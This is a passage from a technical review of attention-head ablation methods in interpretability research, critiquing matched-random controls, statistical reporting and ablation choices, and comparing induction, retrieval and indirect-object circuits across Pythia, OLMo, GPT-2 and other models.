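Accuracy may drop after an ablation because the selected heads matter for the task, or because ablating any equally large set of heads from the same layers might lower it as much. The matched-random null tests the second explanation by ablating random sets of heads and measuring how much accuracy drops. The test compares heads within one model, so it cannot by itself show that two models differ.

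### Building the random sets

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu draws as many random heads from each layer as were selected there, leaving out the selected heads. In Pythia 1B, for example, the greater-than screen selects one head from each of layers 4, 6, 7, 8 and 11. Each of those layers has seven other heads, so there are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible random sets. A researcher ablates a sample of them and reports the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the damage.

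The random heads have to come from the same layers as the selected heads because removing heads lowers accuracy much more in some layers than in others. In OLMo 1B, the successor screen selects five heads from layer 0. Removing five other heads from that layer lowers accuracy by 57.5 percentage points on average. If the random heads had come from the whole model, the selected heads would probably have looked special just because of their layer.

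The test worked well on the 51-million-parameter model that recalls a code word. When Xu ablated the four layer-0 heads whose outputs had become more varied, accuracy fell from 84% to 15%. Ablating four other heads from the same layer left it at 85%. Those four did contribute to predicting ordinary text, since removing them raised the loss there by 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the selected four. As a second control, Xu ablated all 16 heads in the layer. Accuracy fell only slightly further, to 13%, so the other 12 heads contributed almost nothing to recall.

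Random heads from the same layers as the selected heads can still differ from them in ways that affect how much damage removing them does. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested one head in the language model Gemma 4 31B. Removing it did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with outputs of similar size, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with similarly large output matrices.

The four-task panel matches random heads to selected heads only by layer. In most of OLMo's layers, nearly every head is an attention sink, so random sets from those layers contain many heads whose removal has little effect. This makes it fairly easy for the selected heads to show a larger effect than the random ones.

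### The panel's ten-draw table

Xu first compared each selected set in the panel with one random set, then repeated the comparison with ten random sets for four of the screens. Two of these four are the name task's screens. The name-mover screen looks for heads that favour the recipient's name, and the S-inhibition screen looks for heads that favour the giver's.

The table gives changes in top-1 accuracy in percentage points. The ratio is from Xu. The last column is the damage from the selected heads minus the average damage from the random sets, divided by the standard deviation across the random sets. A negative value means the selected heads did less damage than the random average.

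| Screen | Model | Selected heads | Random sets (mean ± SD) | Ratio | Extra damage in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | Pythia 1B | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | – | −1.1 |
| | OLMo 1B | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| | OLMoE 1B-7B | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| S-inhibition | Pythia 1B | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| | OLMo 1B | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| | OLMoE 1B-7B | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 | – | −0.9 |
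| Greater-than | Pythia 1B | −68.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | infinite | – |
| | OLMo 1B | −0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | – | – |
| | OLMoE 1B-7B | −4.6 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | – | about 46 |
| Successor | Pythia 1B | −38.1 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| | OLMo 1B | −80.5 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | OLMoE 1B-7B | −1.7 | −21.3 ± 31.7 | – | −0.6 |

Four sets of selected heads cause large drops that are clearly larger than those from the random sets: the greater-than heads in Pythia, the S-inhibition heads in Pythia and OLMo, and the name-mover heads in OLMoE. The drops from the successor heads are not clearly larger in any of the three models. In OLMo, the selected heads cause an 80.5-point drop, the largest in the table, but random heads from the same layer cause a 57.5-point drop.

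In Pythia, results for the ten random sets on the successor task ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, so at least one set did nearly twice as much damage as the selected heads. The mean loss of 21 points may not describe a typical set. If seven sets had no effect and three caused losses of 70 points each, the mean would be 21 and the SD about 32, close to the reported figures. One would expect such a split if most heads in those layers were dispensable and a few were critical.

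Xu attributes the wide spread to layer 0, where heads process the token embeddings and removing any five is destructive. This explanation fits OLMo but not Pythia, whose five successor heads are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. Random heads from those layers can't include any from layer 0, so Pythia must also have heads above layer 0 whose removal is destructive.

### Why the ratio misleads

Xu describes the 34-fold ratio for OLMoE's name-mover heads as the largest in the panel, but it is large mainly because the random damage is close to zero. With ten draws and an SD of 5.1, the standard error of the mean random damage is 5.1 / √10, or about 1.6 points. The ratio would drop to about 9 if the true mean were one standard error higher, at 2.1 points, and would be negative if it were one standard error lower, because random ablation would then help on average. Across that range, the difference between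 selected-head and random-head damage would stay between about 16 and 19 points.

Comparisons that use a single random set show the same instability. One random set for OLMo's S-inhibition heads happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, and Xu called the resulting ratio "essentially infinite", but with ten random sets the ratio was 4.8. For Pythia's successor heads, the first random set lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, which would give a ratio of 11, but the ratio was 1.8 with ten sets.

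Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, avoid the problem by subtracting the effect of random ablation instead of dividing by it. They studied models that take text, images, video and sound, and zeroed the heads that attend most to the evidence for an answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this lowered accuracy at finding a spoken number in a long recording from 98.3% to 0, while ablating random heads left it at 96.9% on average. The two drops, 98.3 and 1.4 points, have a difference of 96.9 points and a ratio of 70. If random ablation had lowered accuracy by one more point, the difference would be 95.9 points, but the ratio would fall to 41.

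Dividing by the SD has a related weakness, because the SD can also be tiny. Ablating OLMoE's greater-than heads lowers performance by only 4.6 points, yet that drop is about 46 SDs from the random mean. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, warns about a similar case. Ablating ten early heads in OLMo raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.44, which was 36 SDs above five random sets. Ablating another group of heads raised the loss on repeated-token sequences by 1.85, but this was only 1.8 SDs above its random sets, because they varied much more. Results should therefore include both the raw difference and the spread.

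### How many draws are enough

An SD is hard to interpret when the random damage is as lopsided as it seems to be in Pythia. A Monte Carlo p-value makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It counts how many random sets do at least as much damage as the selected heads:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random sets, and k is the number of those that match or exceed the selected set. Adding 1 to each treats the selected set as one of the possible draws, so p is never zero.

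With ten draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so no result in the panel's table can reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, however large its effect. For Pythia's successor heads, k is at least 1, so p is at least 2/11, or about 0.18. Xu would need at least 19 draws for any result to reach 0.05.

Assuming that the damage from random heads is normally distributed can give a smaller p-value. For OLMoE's name-mover heads, a t-test on the published mean and SD gives p ≈ 0.005, so their effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But this assumption would be unsafe for the successor heads.

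Testing many sets of heads requires still stronger evidence for each, since some will do well by luck. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 12 sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. They used 20 random sets for most comparisons, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. For the two strongest results they drew 250 random sets, and none matched the selected heads. This gave a p-value of 1/251, or 0.004, which rose to 0.048 after correcting for 12 tests. The panel's table also has 12 comparisons, so the same standard would require about 240 random sets for each.

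Xu applies several screens to each task and calls the most damaging one primary, which adds another source of luck. If four random sets each had an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the probability that at least one passed would be 19%. A fair comparison for the primary screen would therefore be the most damaging of several random sets rather than an average one.

### No ten-draw comparison for previous-token heads

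The ten-draw table has no row for the previous-token set, although several of the panel's main results come from that set. When it is ablated, Pythia drops 82 points on the name task, OLMoE drops 57.6 points on the successor task, 37.6 on the city task and 6 on the greater-than task, and OLMo drops 32 points on the city task. Xu names this set as the primary screen in all five cases. The table also has no row for the city screen or the induction set.

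For three of the tasks, the panel's charts include a comparison with five random heads, but these come from the same layers as the task-specific heads. The previous-token set is larger, and its heads are in other layers. A drop of 82 points is unlikely to be due to chance, because Pythia's random sets for the two name-task screens changed accuracy by only a few points on average. But those sets came mostly from late layers, and Xu reports in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* that previous-token heads concentrate in layers 0 to 3.

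The random-head control casts more doubt on OLMoE's successor result. Ablating random sets matched to its successor heads, two of which are in layer 0, caused an average drop of 21.3 points (SD 31.7), and one set caused a drop of 43 points. Xu recommends relying on the previous-token ablation instead, saying that it isn't concentrated in layer 0 and has a "clean matched-random control", but gives no figures for that control. At least one of the strongest previous-token heads is in layer 0, so ablating eight random heads from matching layers could do substantial damage.

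The method paper reports random controls for both the induction and previous-token sets on the repeated-token sequences, but these don't fill the gap. In each model, the control values for the two sets are identical to two decimal places: 4.40% for Pythia, 2.20% for OLMo and 1.30% for OLMoE. The sets differ in size and layers, so separately drawn controls would be very unlikely to match this closely. Xu probably reused one set of results, in which case at least one of the comparisons is not properly matched.

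### A random set that raised accuracy ninefold

Xu also checked how much the choice of random heads matters. Pythia 1B normally gets 4.05% right on the repeated-token sequences. With the threshold lowered to 10, the induction screen selects 11 heads in this model. When Xu ablated one random set matched to those 11 heads, accuracy rose to 36.05%.

Eight further random sets gave these results:

| Model | No ablation | First random set | Eight more sets (mean ± SD) | Range of the eight |
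|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% ± 8.20 | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% ± 0.40 | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% ± 3.49 | 3.85% to 15.60% |

The first Pythia set's result was extreme but not entirely due to chance, since another set reached 28.30% and the average was still about twice the normal accuracy. Xu ablated several parts of the first set separately, including its attention sinks, but none of these ablations reproduced the gain. Leaving the suspected heads out of the set didn't remove the gain either, so its cause remains unknown.

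So removing random heads can improve a model's score, sometimes by a lot. If Xu had compared the induction heads only with the first random set, the effect of removing the induction heads would have seemed about 32 points larger than it does when compared with the unablated model.

Xu recommends at least five draws when a random set has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small and in the expected direction. The panel's successor task shows why this rule is risky. Pythia's first random set caused a drop of only 3.4 points, which would have counted as small, but one of the ten later sets caused a drop of 73 points.

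Kadir and Sonntag found that the spread also depends on the intervention. They blocked heads from attending to the image in one test and forced heads to attend to a chosen region in another. Blocking random sets of heads had almost no effect, with average scores within 0.004 of zero. Forcing the attention of random sets gave scores from −0.34 to +0.84, a range that included the score of every selected set. The random sets in both tests came from the same layers, so a researcher can't tell from the layers alone how many draws a comparison needs.

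### Huang's audit of head ablation

A comparison with random heads is only useful if the ablation disables the intended heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small and found that the code did not disable the heads it was meant to.

Researchers usually disable a head with a hook, a piece of code that changes values while the model runs. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication removes that head. The audited code set 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication, when each number mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so it removed a small part of every head's output.

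Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt contains four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the correct answer is the fourth word. Across the model's 144 heads, the correlation between the effects measured by the two methods was 0.057. None of the five heads that seemed most important under one method were in the top five under the other. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* avoids this error because Xu places the hook before the multiplication.

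#### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0% of a set of simple additions. Accuracy can't fall any further on the additions, and on the copying task it can stay the same even when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes smoothly on both tasks.

All three models start at 99.6% accuracy on the greater-than task, so accuracy can miss weaker effects. Pythia's random sets changed accuracy by 0.0 ± 0.0 points, which means they almost never turned a right answer into a wrong one, but they may still have made the model less confident. In OLMo, the selected heads lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but lowered the logit difference by 1.98. The ten-draw table covers only accuracy, so it can't show how unusual that drop is compared with random heads.

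The repeated-token sequences have the opposite problem. OLMo gets 20 of 2,000 right (1.00%), and ablating its induction heads reduces this to one.

#### Held-out prompts and 1,000 draws

Testing heads on the same prompts used to select them exaggerates their effect, because some heads rank highly by luck. Huang split 200 copying prompts in half, chose the five heads with the largest effect on one half and measured their effect on the other. The ranking was nearly the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

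On the second half, removing one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets matched the chosen five (p = 0.001).

This problem is smaller in the panel because its screens select heads by attention rather than damage. The problem returns when Xu compares the damage from several screens and names the one with the largest damage as primary, because this comparison uses the same prompts used to measure the reported drop.

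Huang could use 1,000 random draws because they required no extra ablations. Huang removed each of the 144 heads once, then averaged the recorded effects over random groups of five. This method ignores interactions between heads, which can be large. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, removing the four selected heads one at a time lowered the score by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points, a total of 37, while removing them together lowered it by 69. Group ablations like those in the panel need a separate run for each random set.

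#### Whether the heads are specific to the task

Heads can affect a task more than every random set does and still not be specific to it, because many tasks may need them. To test whether the chosen heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). Huang then ran the experiment once more with 500 prompts per task, having committed to report the result whatever it was. The difference for the chosen heads fell to 0.056, and p rose to 0.274. These heads still affected copying more than any random set did, so they clearly matter for copying, but there is no reliable evidence that they matter more for copying than for addition. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the chosen heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001).

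The same doubt applies to OLMo's successor heads, which are heads 0, 1, 2, 10 and 13 of layer 0. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery*, Xu found the same five heads as a group using a different method, which looks for heads whose attention becomes focused on the same prompts. Xu also found that removing them raised the loss on repeated-token sequences by 1.85, slightly more than removing all 16 heads in the layer (1.78). Heads this important for copying can't be specialised for finding the next item in a sequence. The panel's matched-random null can't detect this, because it only compares different heads on a single task.

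### Zero or mean ablation

Xu's papers describe the ablation itself in different ways:

| Paper by Xu | What replaces a head's output |
|---|---|
| *Spectral Probe-Circuits* | Zeros |
| *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* | Zeros |
| *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery* | Zeros |
| *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (the four-task panel) | The average over the batch of prompts |

The panel paper presents its method description as a summary of the one in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and does not mention the change. Xu may have switched methods for the panel or described the old one incorrectly. If the panel actually used zeros, some of the measured damage could come from zeroing itself, which gives later layers unfamiliar inputs. Huang acknowledges this limitation of zero ablation but did not test the alternative. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*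 (2026) describes mean ablation as only a partial remedy.

The difference between zero ablation and mean ablation is especially important for prompts built from templates. In the city task, every prompt ends with a name followed by "lives in". At the final "in", a previous-token head attends to "lives", so it copies much the same information on every prompt. Zero ablation removes that information, while mean ablation leaves most of it in place if Xu averaged each position separately, which the panel paper doesn't specify. At "lives", the same head attends to the name, which varies, so mean ablation removes what it copies there. If Xu used mean ablation this way, the panel's drops measure the loss of information that differs between prompts, such as names, cities and years.

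Using random sets helps with either method, because the selected and random heads undergo the same replacement. It doesn't entirely remove the problem, since setting a head to zero causes a bigger disturbance when its average output is large, and strongly selective heads may differ from random ones in the size of their average output.

### The five outcomes

Xu sorts the panel's results into five categories:

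| Outcome | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest effect of any screen in that model, and at least 3 times the random damage |
| Secondary cause | Usually a drop of at least 10 points and at least 3 times the random damage, but another screen has a larger effect |
| Correlate | Little or no damage, although the heads attend as expected; later layers appear to receive the answer already worked out |
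| Interferer | Ablation improves accuracy, both for the group and for its heads one at a time |
| Null | Within about 1 SD of the random mean, and no more than 2 times the random damage |

"Null" here describes the selected heads, not the random comparison. Ablating a group of heads may not distinguish a correlate from a null, so Xu relies on extra evidence to call a set a correlate, such as the model doing no worse when a whole group of late heads is missing.

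The sign of the effect matters as well as its size. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery*, Xu found a group of 22 heads in OLMoE whose effect was at least 5.6 standard deviations from the random mean, but removing them lowered the loss. A test based only on the size of the effect would have counted these heads as a circuit.

Several results in the panel don't meet the criteria for their labels. OLMo's name-mover heads are labeled a partial secondary cause, but their ratio of 1.8 and extra damage of 0.8 SDs would make them a null. Pythia's successor heads also meet both conditions for a null, but Xu labels them a joint primary cause with the previous-token set. OLMo's successor heads, with a ratio of 1.4, are labeled primary but don't fit any category, because their extra damage of 1.3 SDs is slightly too large for a null.

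Ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads raises its accuracy on the name task by 26 points. Xu classes this as a null because no individual head produces the gain, but it is hard to call a 26-point change no effect without comparing it with the effect of ablating random sets of the same number of heads.

The threshold of 3 times the drop from random sets of heads is also too easy to meet when the random sets cause no drop. On the greater-than task, the random sets cause a drop of 0.0 points, so OLMoE's five selected heads pass with a drop of 4.6 points, and even OLMo's drop of 0.6 points would pass.

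## Copying repeated text, where models agree most

The best evidence that model families share a circuit comes from copying repeated text, a simpler task than the four in the panel. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the model should predict B. Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B all depend on the same two types of head to do this, although the heads are in different layers.

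### The two-step mechanism

Copying takes two steps, as in the "Mary Smith" example. When B follows A, a previous-token head marks B as "preceded by A", and this mark becomes part of B's key. When A appears again, the query of an induction head in a later layer matches that key, and the head copies B. This method therefore needs a model with at least two layers.

Elhage and colleagues discovered the mechanism in 2021 in small models with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. In the model they examined most closely, a single first-layer head fed the keys of several second-layer heads. These second-layer heads could continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so they weren't relying on memorised word pairs.

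*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to 34 transformers. At every size, models with more than one layer formed induction heads in a short period early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers argued that induction heads might account for most of this ability, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

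To study large models, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. These heads attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and make the model more likely to predict it. A head can meet this definition without relying on a previous-token head. For example, if a model stores positions in its residual stream, one head could read the position of the earlier occurrence and another could attend to the next position. A researcher therefore has to test both steps to show that two models share the two-step mechanism.

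### Removing the induction heads

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu ablated every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50 in each panel model. The test used the 2,000 artificial sequences that end with a repeated token.

| Model | Induction heads (layer.head) | Accuracy before | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.4, 7.0, 7.1 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
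| OLMo 1B | 2.11, 4.12, 12.8 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5.10, 7.0, 9.8, 12.14 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Removing three or four heads eliminated nearly all the correct answers in each model. In Pythia and OLMo, removing random heads from the same layers slightly raised accuracy.

The result for OLMoE is less clear, because ablating the random heads lowered accuracy by 3.50 points (70 of the model's 96 correct answers), and ablating the induction heads lowered it by 4.80. Xu suggests that those layers contain many other heads involved in induction. Later draws, which excluded every head with a selectivity of at least 10, fit this explanation, since none of them lowered OLMoE's accuracy below 3.85%. But the 1.30% accuracy after the original random ablation comes from a single draw, which may not be properly matched to the four induction heads.

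Some of the agreement between models follows from the task. B is a random token, so the model has to get it from the earlier text, and only attention heads can carry it to the final position. The most direct way to do this is for a head to attend to B, which is what the induction screen tests for.

### What the low baselines mean

Xu concludes that the induction heads are "causally necessary" in all three models, but this rests on few correct answers. Before any ablation, each model made B its top prediction in at most 5% of the sequences (81 for Pythia, 20 for OLMo and 96 for OLMoE). The models can still copy B, since guessing randomly among the 9,900 possible tokens would give about 0.2 correct answers in 2,000.

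A low baseline can make a head look more necessary than it is. If the correct token is only just ahead of the next most likely one, a small reduction in the correct token's logit makes the answer wrong. The same reduction might not affect accuracy in a text where the model is confident.

Xu also ran the test on a 124-million-parameter model with a higher baseline accuracy of 16.1%. Removing six heads lowered accuracy to 0.85%, while removing random heads lowered it to 10.6%. Three of the six were induction heads, and removing any one of them alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The other three were previous-token heads, and removing any one of those alone lowered it by at most 1 point.

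Xu also tested the heads on ordinary web text, at positions where the next token had already appeared earlier in the text. In OLMoE, removing the four induction heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and affected the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. This suggests that the heads also matter outside the artificial sequences in OLMoE, the model where the artificial test was least convincing. However, Xu reports only the ratios, not the size of the drops. Xu found an effect in the same direction in a similar test on Pythia 410M, but reports no such test for Pythia 1B or OLMo 1B.

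### Removing the previous-token heads

If the models use the two-step mechanism, removing the previous-token heads should also stop them from copying. When Xu removed these heads, accuracy fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.30% in OLMoE.

Pythia gives the clearest result because its previous-token and induction sets share no heads. In OLMo and OLMoE the sets overlap, so removing the previous-token set also removes some of the induction heads.

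An induction head can use only previous-token heads in earlier layers. OLMo's most selective previous-token head is in layer 11, but two of the model's three induction heads are in layers 2 and 4, so they can't use it. If those two rely on previous-token heads at all, they must rely on weaker ones in layers 0 to 3. Xu removed all nine previous-token heads together, so the test doesn't show which ones the induction heads use.

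### How many heads each model needs

Xu repeated the induction ablation with different selectivity thresholds. A lower threshold selects more heads. This table shows how many of the 2,000 sequences each model still got right, with the number of heads removed in brackets where Xu reports it:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 20 | 96 |
| Selectivity of 100 or more | – | 1 (2 heads) | about 1 (3 heads) |
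| 50 or more | 5 (3 heads) | 1 (3 heads) | 0 (4 heads) |
| 30 or more | 1 (6 heads) | 1 | 0 (4 heads) |
| 10 or more | 0 (11 heads) | 1 | 0 |

Xu concludes from these results that the models distribute the task differently across attention heads. OLMo relies on two highly selective heads and OLMoE on four, while Pythia uses six or more, some of which also act as attention sinks.

The evidence for this difference is weak. Removing three heads from Pythia 1B leaves 6% of its correct answers, and removing two from OLMo leaves 5%. The case for a larger circuit in Pythia 1B therefore depends on what happens to the last five correct answers. Pythia 410M is better evidence that copying can be spread over many heads. Its accuracy fell from 3.7% to 0.85% when Xu removed three heads, to 0.10% with eight and to zero with eleven.

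### Copying whole blocks of text

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested copying with prompts that make the repetition much more obvious. Each prompt is 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The score, called the induction gain, is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. GPT-2 small's loss falls from 12.61 in the first block to 0.21 in the second, where it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 81%. Xu's low baselines may therefore be due more to the limited information in one repeated pair than to a general inability to copy.

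Before running these prompts, Wang used the models' weights to work out which heads were likely to communicate. For each pair of heads, the calculation compares what the earlier one writes with what the later one reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the earlier head's write matrix, R is one of the later head's read matrices, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is zero if the later head can't read anything the earlier one writes, and it rises as the directions the later head reads align more closely with those the earlier head writes.

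In GPT-2 small, one previous-token head had the strongest connection to the keys of all five main induction heads. The two-step mechanism requires this connection, and Wang found it without using any text.

Wang then linked the strongly connected heads and divided the resulting network into communities. In six models, Wang mean-ablated the community where the induction heads were concentrated and, in a separate test, the five heads that best fit the induction pattern. The last two columns show the effect of ablating random sets of heads the same size as the community.

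| Model | Heads in community | Gain lost: five induction heads | Gain lost: whole community | Gain lost: random, same layers | Gain lost: random, outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
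| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Removing the community nearly eliminated copying in all six models. The results are clearest in GPT-2 small and medium, where removing random heads had almost no effect. In GPT-2 large, removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, so much of the damage was probably not specific to copying. The same-layer control for Pythia-2.8B is unfair because the community occupies so much of the model that half of the "random" heads also belong to it. Removing the same number of random heads from outside the community reduced the gain by only 2.9%.

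GPT-Neo provides no useful evidence either way, because disabling random heads from the same layers did nearly as much damage as disabling the community. Wang treats the result as a caveat. The model seems unusually fragile, with 43% of the variance in its residual stream along a single direction. Deleting two random directions from the stream removed 60% to 98% of the model's induction gain, compared with at most 3% in six GPT-2 and Pythia models.

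#### Backup heads

The five main induction heads in Pythia-160M were less essential in Wang's test than Xu's results would suggest. When Xu removed two of them, accuracy fell from 4.7% to 0.05%. When Wang removed all five, the model kept 40% of its induction gain. The two tests used different ablation methods and prompts, but the contrast shows that heads can be necessary in one copying test and partly replaceable in another.

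The percentages in the table can also make a loss look smaller than it is. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five heads reduced the gain by only 4.7%. The model could still copy, but the typical probability it gave the correct token in the second block fell from about 82% to 54%.

In GPT-2 small, other heads can also take over the first step. Removing the previous-token head with the strongest connections reduced the gain by only 1.9%. Removing the community's 24 other heads, not counting the five induction heads, reduced it by 13.5%. When Wang removed all 25 together, the gain fell by 72.9%, far more than the two separate losses combined. Some of the 24 heads can probably replace the previous-token head when it is missing. Researchers who remove only one head at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need this step.

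### A similar circuit without attention

Mamba models have no attention heads. They carry information forward in a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that they update at each token. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Mamba models with transformers using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors down into a small number of active features. Most of the features were similar in the two architectures, and so was the structure of their induction circuits.

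The researchers also found a difference, which they call the "Off-by-One motif". Mamba writes information about a token into its state at the next token's position. In the sequence A B, information about A enters the state at B. A previous-token head also moves information about A to B's position, so Mamba may be able to do the first step without a separate component.

This is evidence that the two architectures share at least part of an algorithm. They can't share a type of attention pattern, because Mamba has no attention, so a comparison based only on attention patterns would miss the similarity.

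### Finding facts in long documents

Models also copy when they answer a question by finding the relevant passage in a document, using attention heads called retrieval heads that attend to the passage. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, studied these heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built eight tasks that involve extracting facts from the annual reports that US companies file with the financial regulator. For each task, they ranked a model's retrieval heads, removed the highest-ranked ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

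Within each model, removing the heads chosen for one task usually harmed the others too, so the tasks seem to draw on a common pool of heads. The researchers then compared the models in two ways, using R², the share of the variation in one model's results that another model's results account for:

| Comparison between models | R² |
|---|---|
| Which tasks' heads do the most damage when removed | 0.02 to 0.15 |
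| Which tasks lose the most accuracy | 0.18 to 0.59 |

If the heads chosen for finding a company's revenue are the most damaging to remove in one model, that barely helps predict whether the heads chosen for the same task will be the most damaging in another. Which tasks are fragile in one model better predicts which are fragile in another, though both sets of figures are rough because they cover only eight tasks.

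Anand and colleagues also checked that the heads carry the answers. After an ablation, restoring the retrieval heads' original outputs recovered much or nearly all of the probability that the correct answer had lost. Restoring random heads, or other heads from the same layers, did not.

The researchers conclude that the models use different populations of heads but are vulnerable on the same tasks. The low R² values are good evidence that the models divide the work among their retrieval heads differently, but not that they use different types of head, because the researchers looked for retrieval heads in all three. The same tasks could also be fragile in every model without a shared circuit, since a task that is hard for all of them could be the first to fail whichever heads perform it.

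## Working out who receives the object

The name task takes more than the two steps needed to copy repeated text, because the model has to detect that one name appears twice and then answer with the other. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the person who receives the object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does it. Xu based the panel's screens for this task on the circuit they found.

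### One sentence through GPT-2 small

The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Together they find the names in the text, rule out the name that appears twice and output the one that remains. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", the heads work as follows:

| Head type (number of heads) | Works at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2) | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
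| Induction (4) | second "John" | "went" | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it appeared first |
| Duplicate-token (3) | second "John" | first "John" | Sends the same signal by a direct route |
| S-inhibition (4) | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover (3) | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover (2) | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
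| Backup name-mover (8) | final "to" | varies | Replaces the name-movers if they are missing |

The induction heads play a different role here than in copying. Predicting "went" again would not help, so later heads use the induction heads' output only to locate the first "John".

The S in S-inhibition stands for "subject", the person who gives the object. These heads pick up the pointer at the second "John" and change the name-movers' queries, so that the name-movers attend to "Mary". Their output carries two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, and found that:

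logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when it is correct and −1 when it indicates the other person. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the other signal. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model gave "John" the higher logit.

The researchers worked backwards from the prediction using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head passes to chosen later components while holding the other heads fixed. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect the name-movers' queries, and so on. They also tested what the name-movers write by simulating one attending fully to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The panel's screens use only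 attention, so they can't check what a head writes.

Two further tests support this account of the circuit. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the heads outside it, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They also reasoned that a model that rules out repeated names should make more errors if both names are repeated. Adding a sentence that mentioned the recipient again raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the giver's name a higher probability than the recipient's from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding one that mentioned the giver again lowered it to 0.4%.

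The circuit is still incomplete. A search designed to expose gaps in it found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so heads outside the circuit can also contribute.

### Name-movers that the model can lose

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers, the heads that contribute most directly to the right answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Unexpectedly, backup heads had taken over, and one of the negative name-movers began to raise the right name's logit. The researchers suggest that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, may be the cause, but they did not test this.

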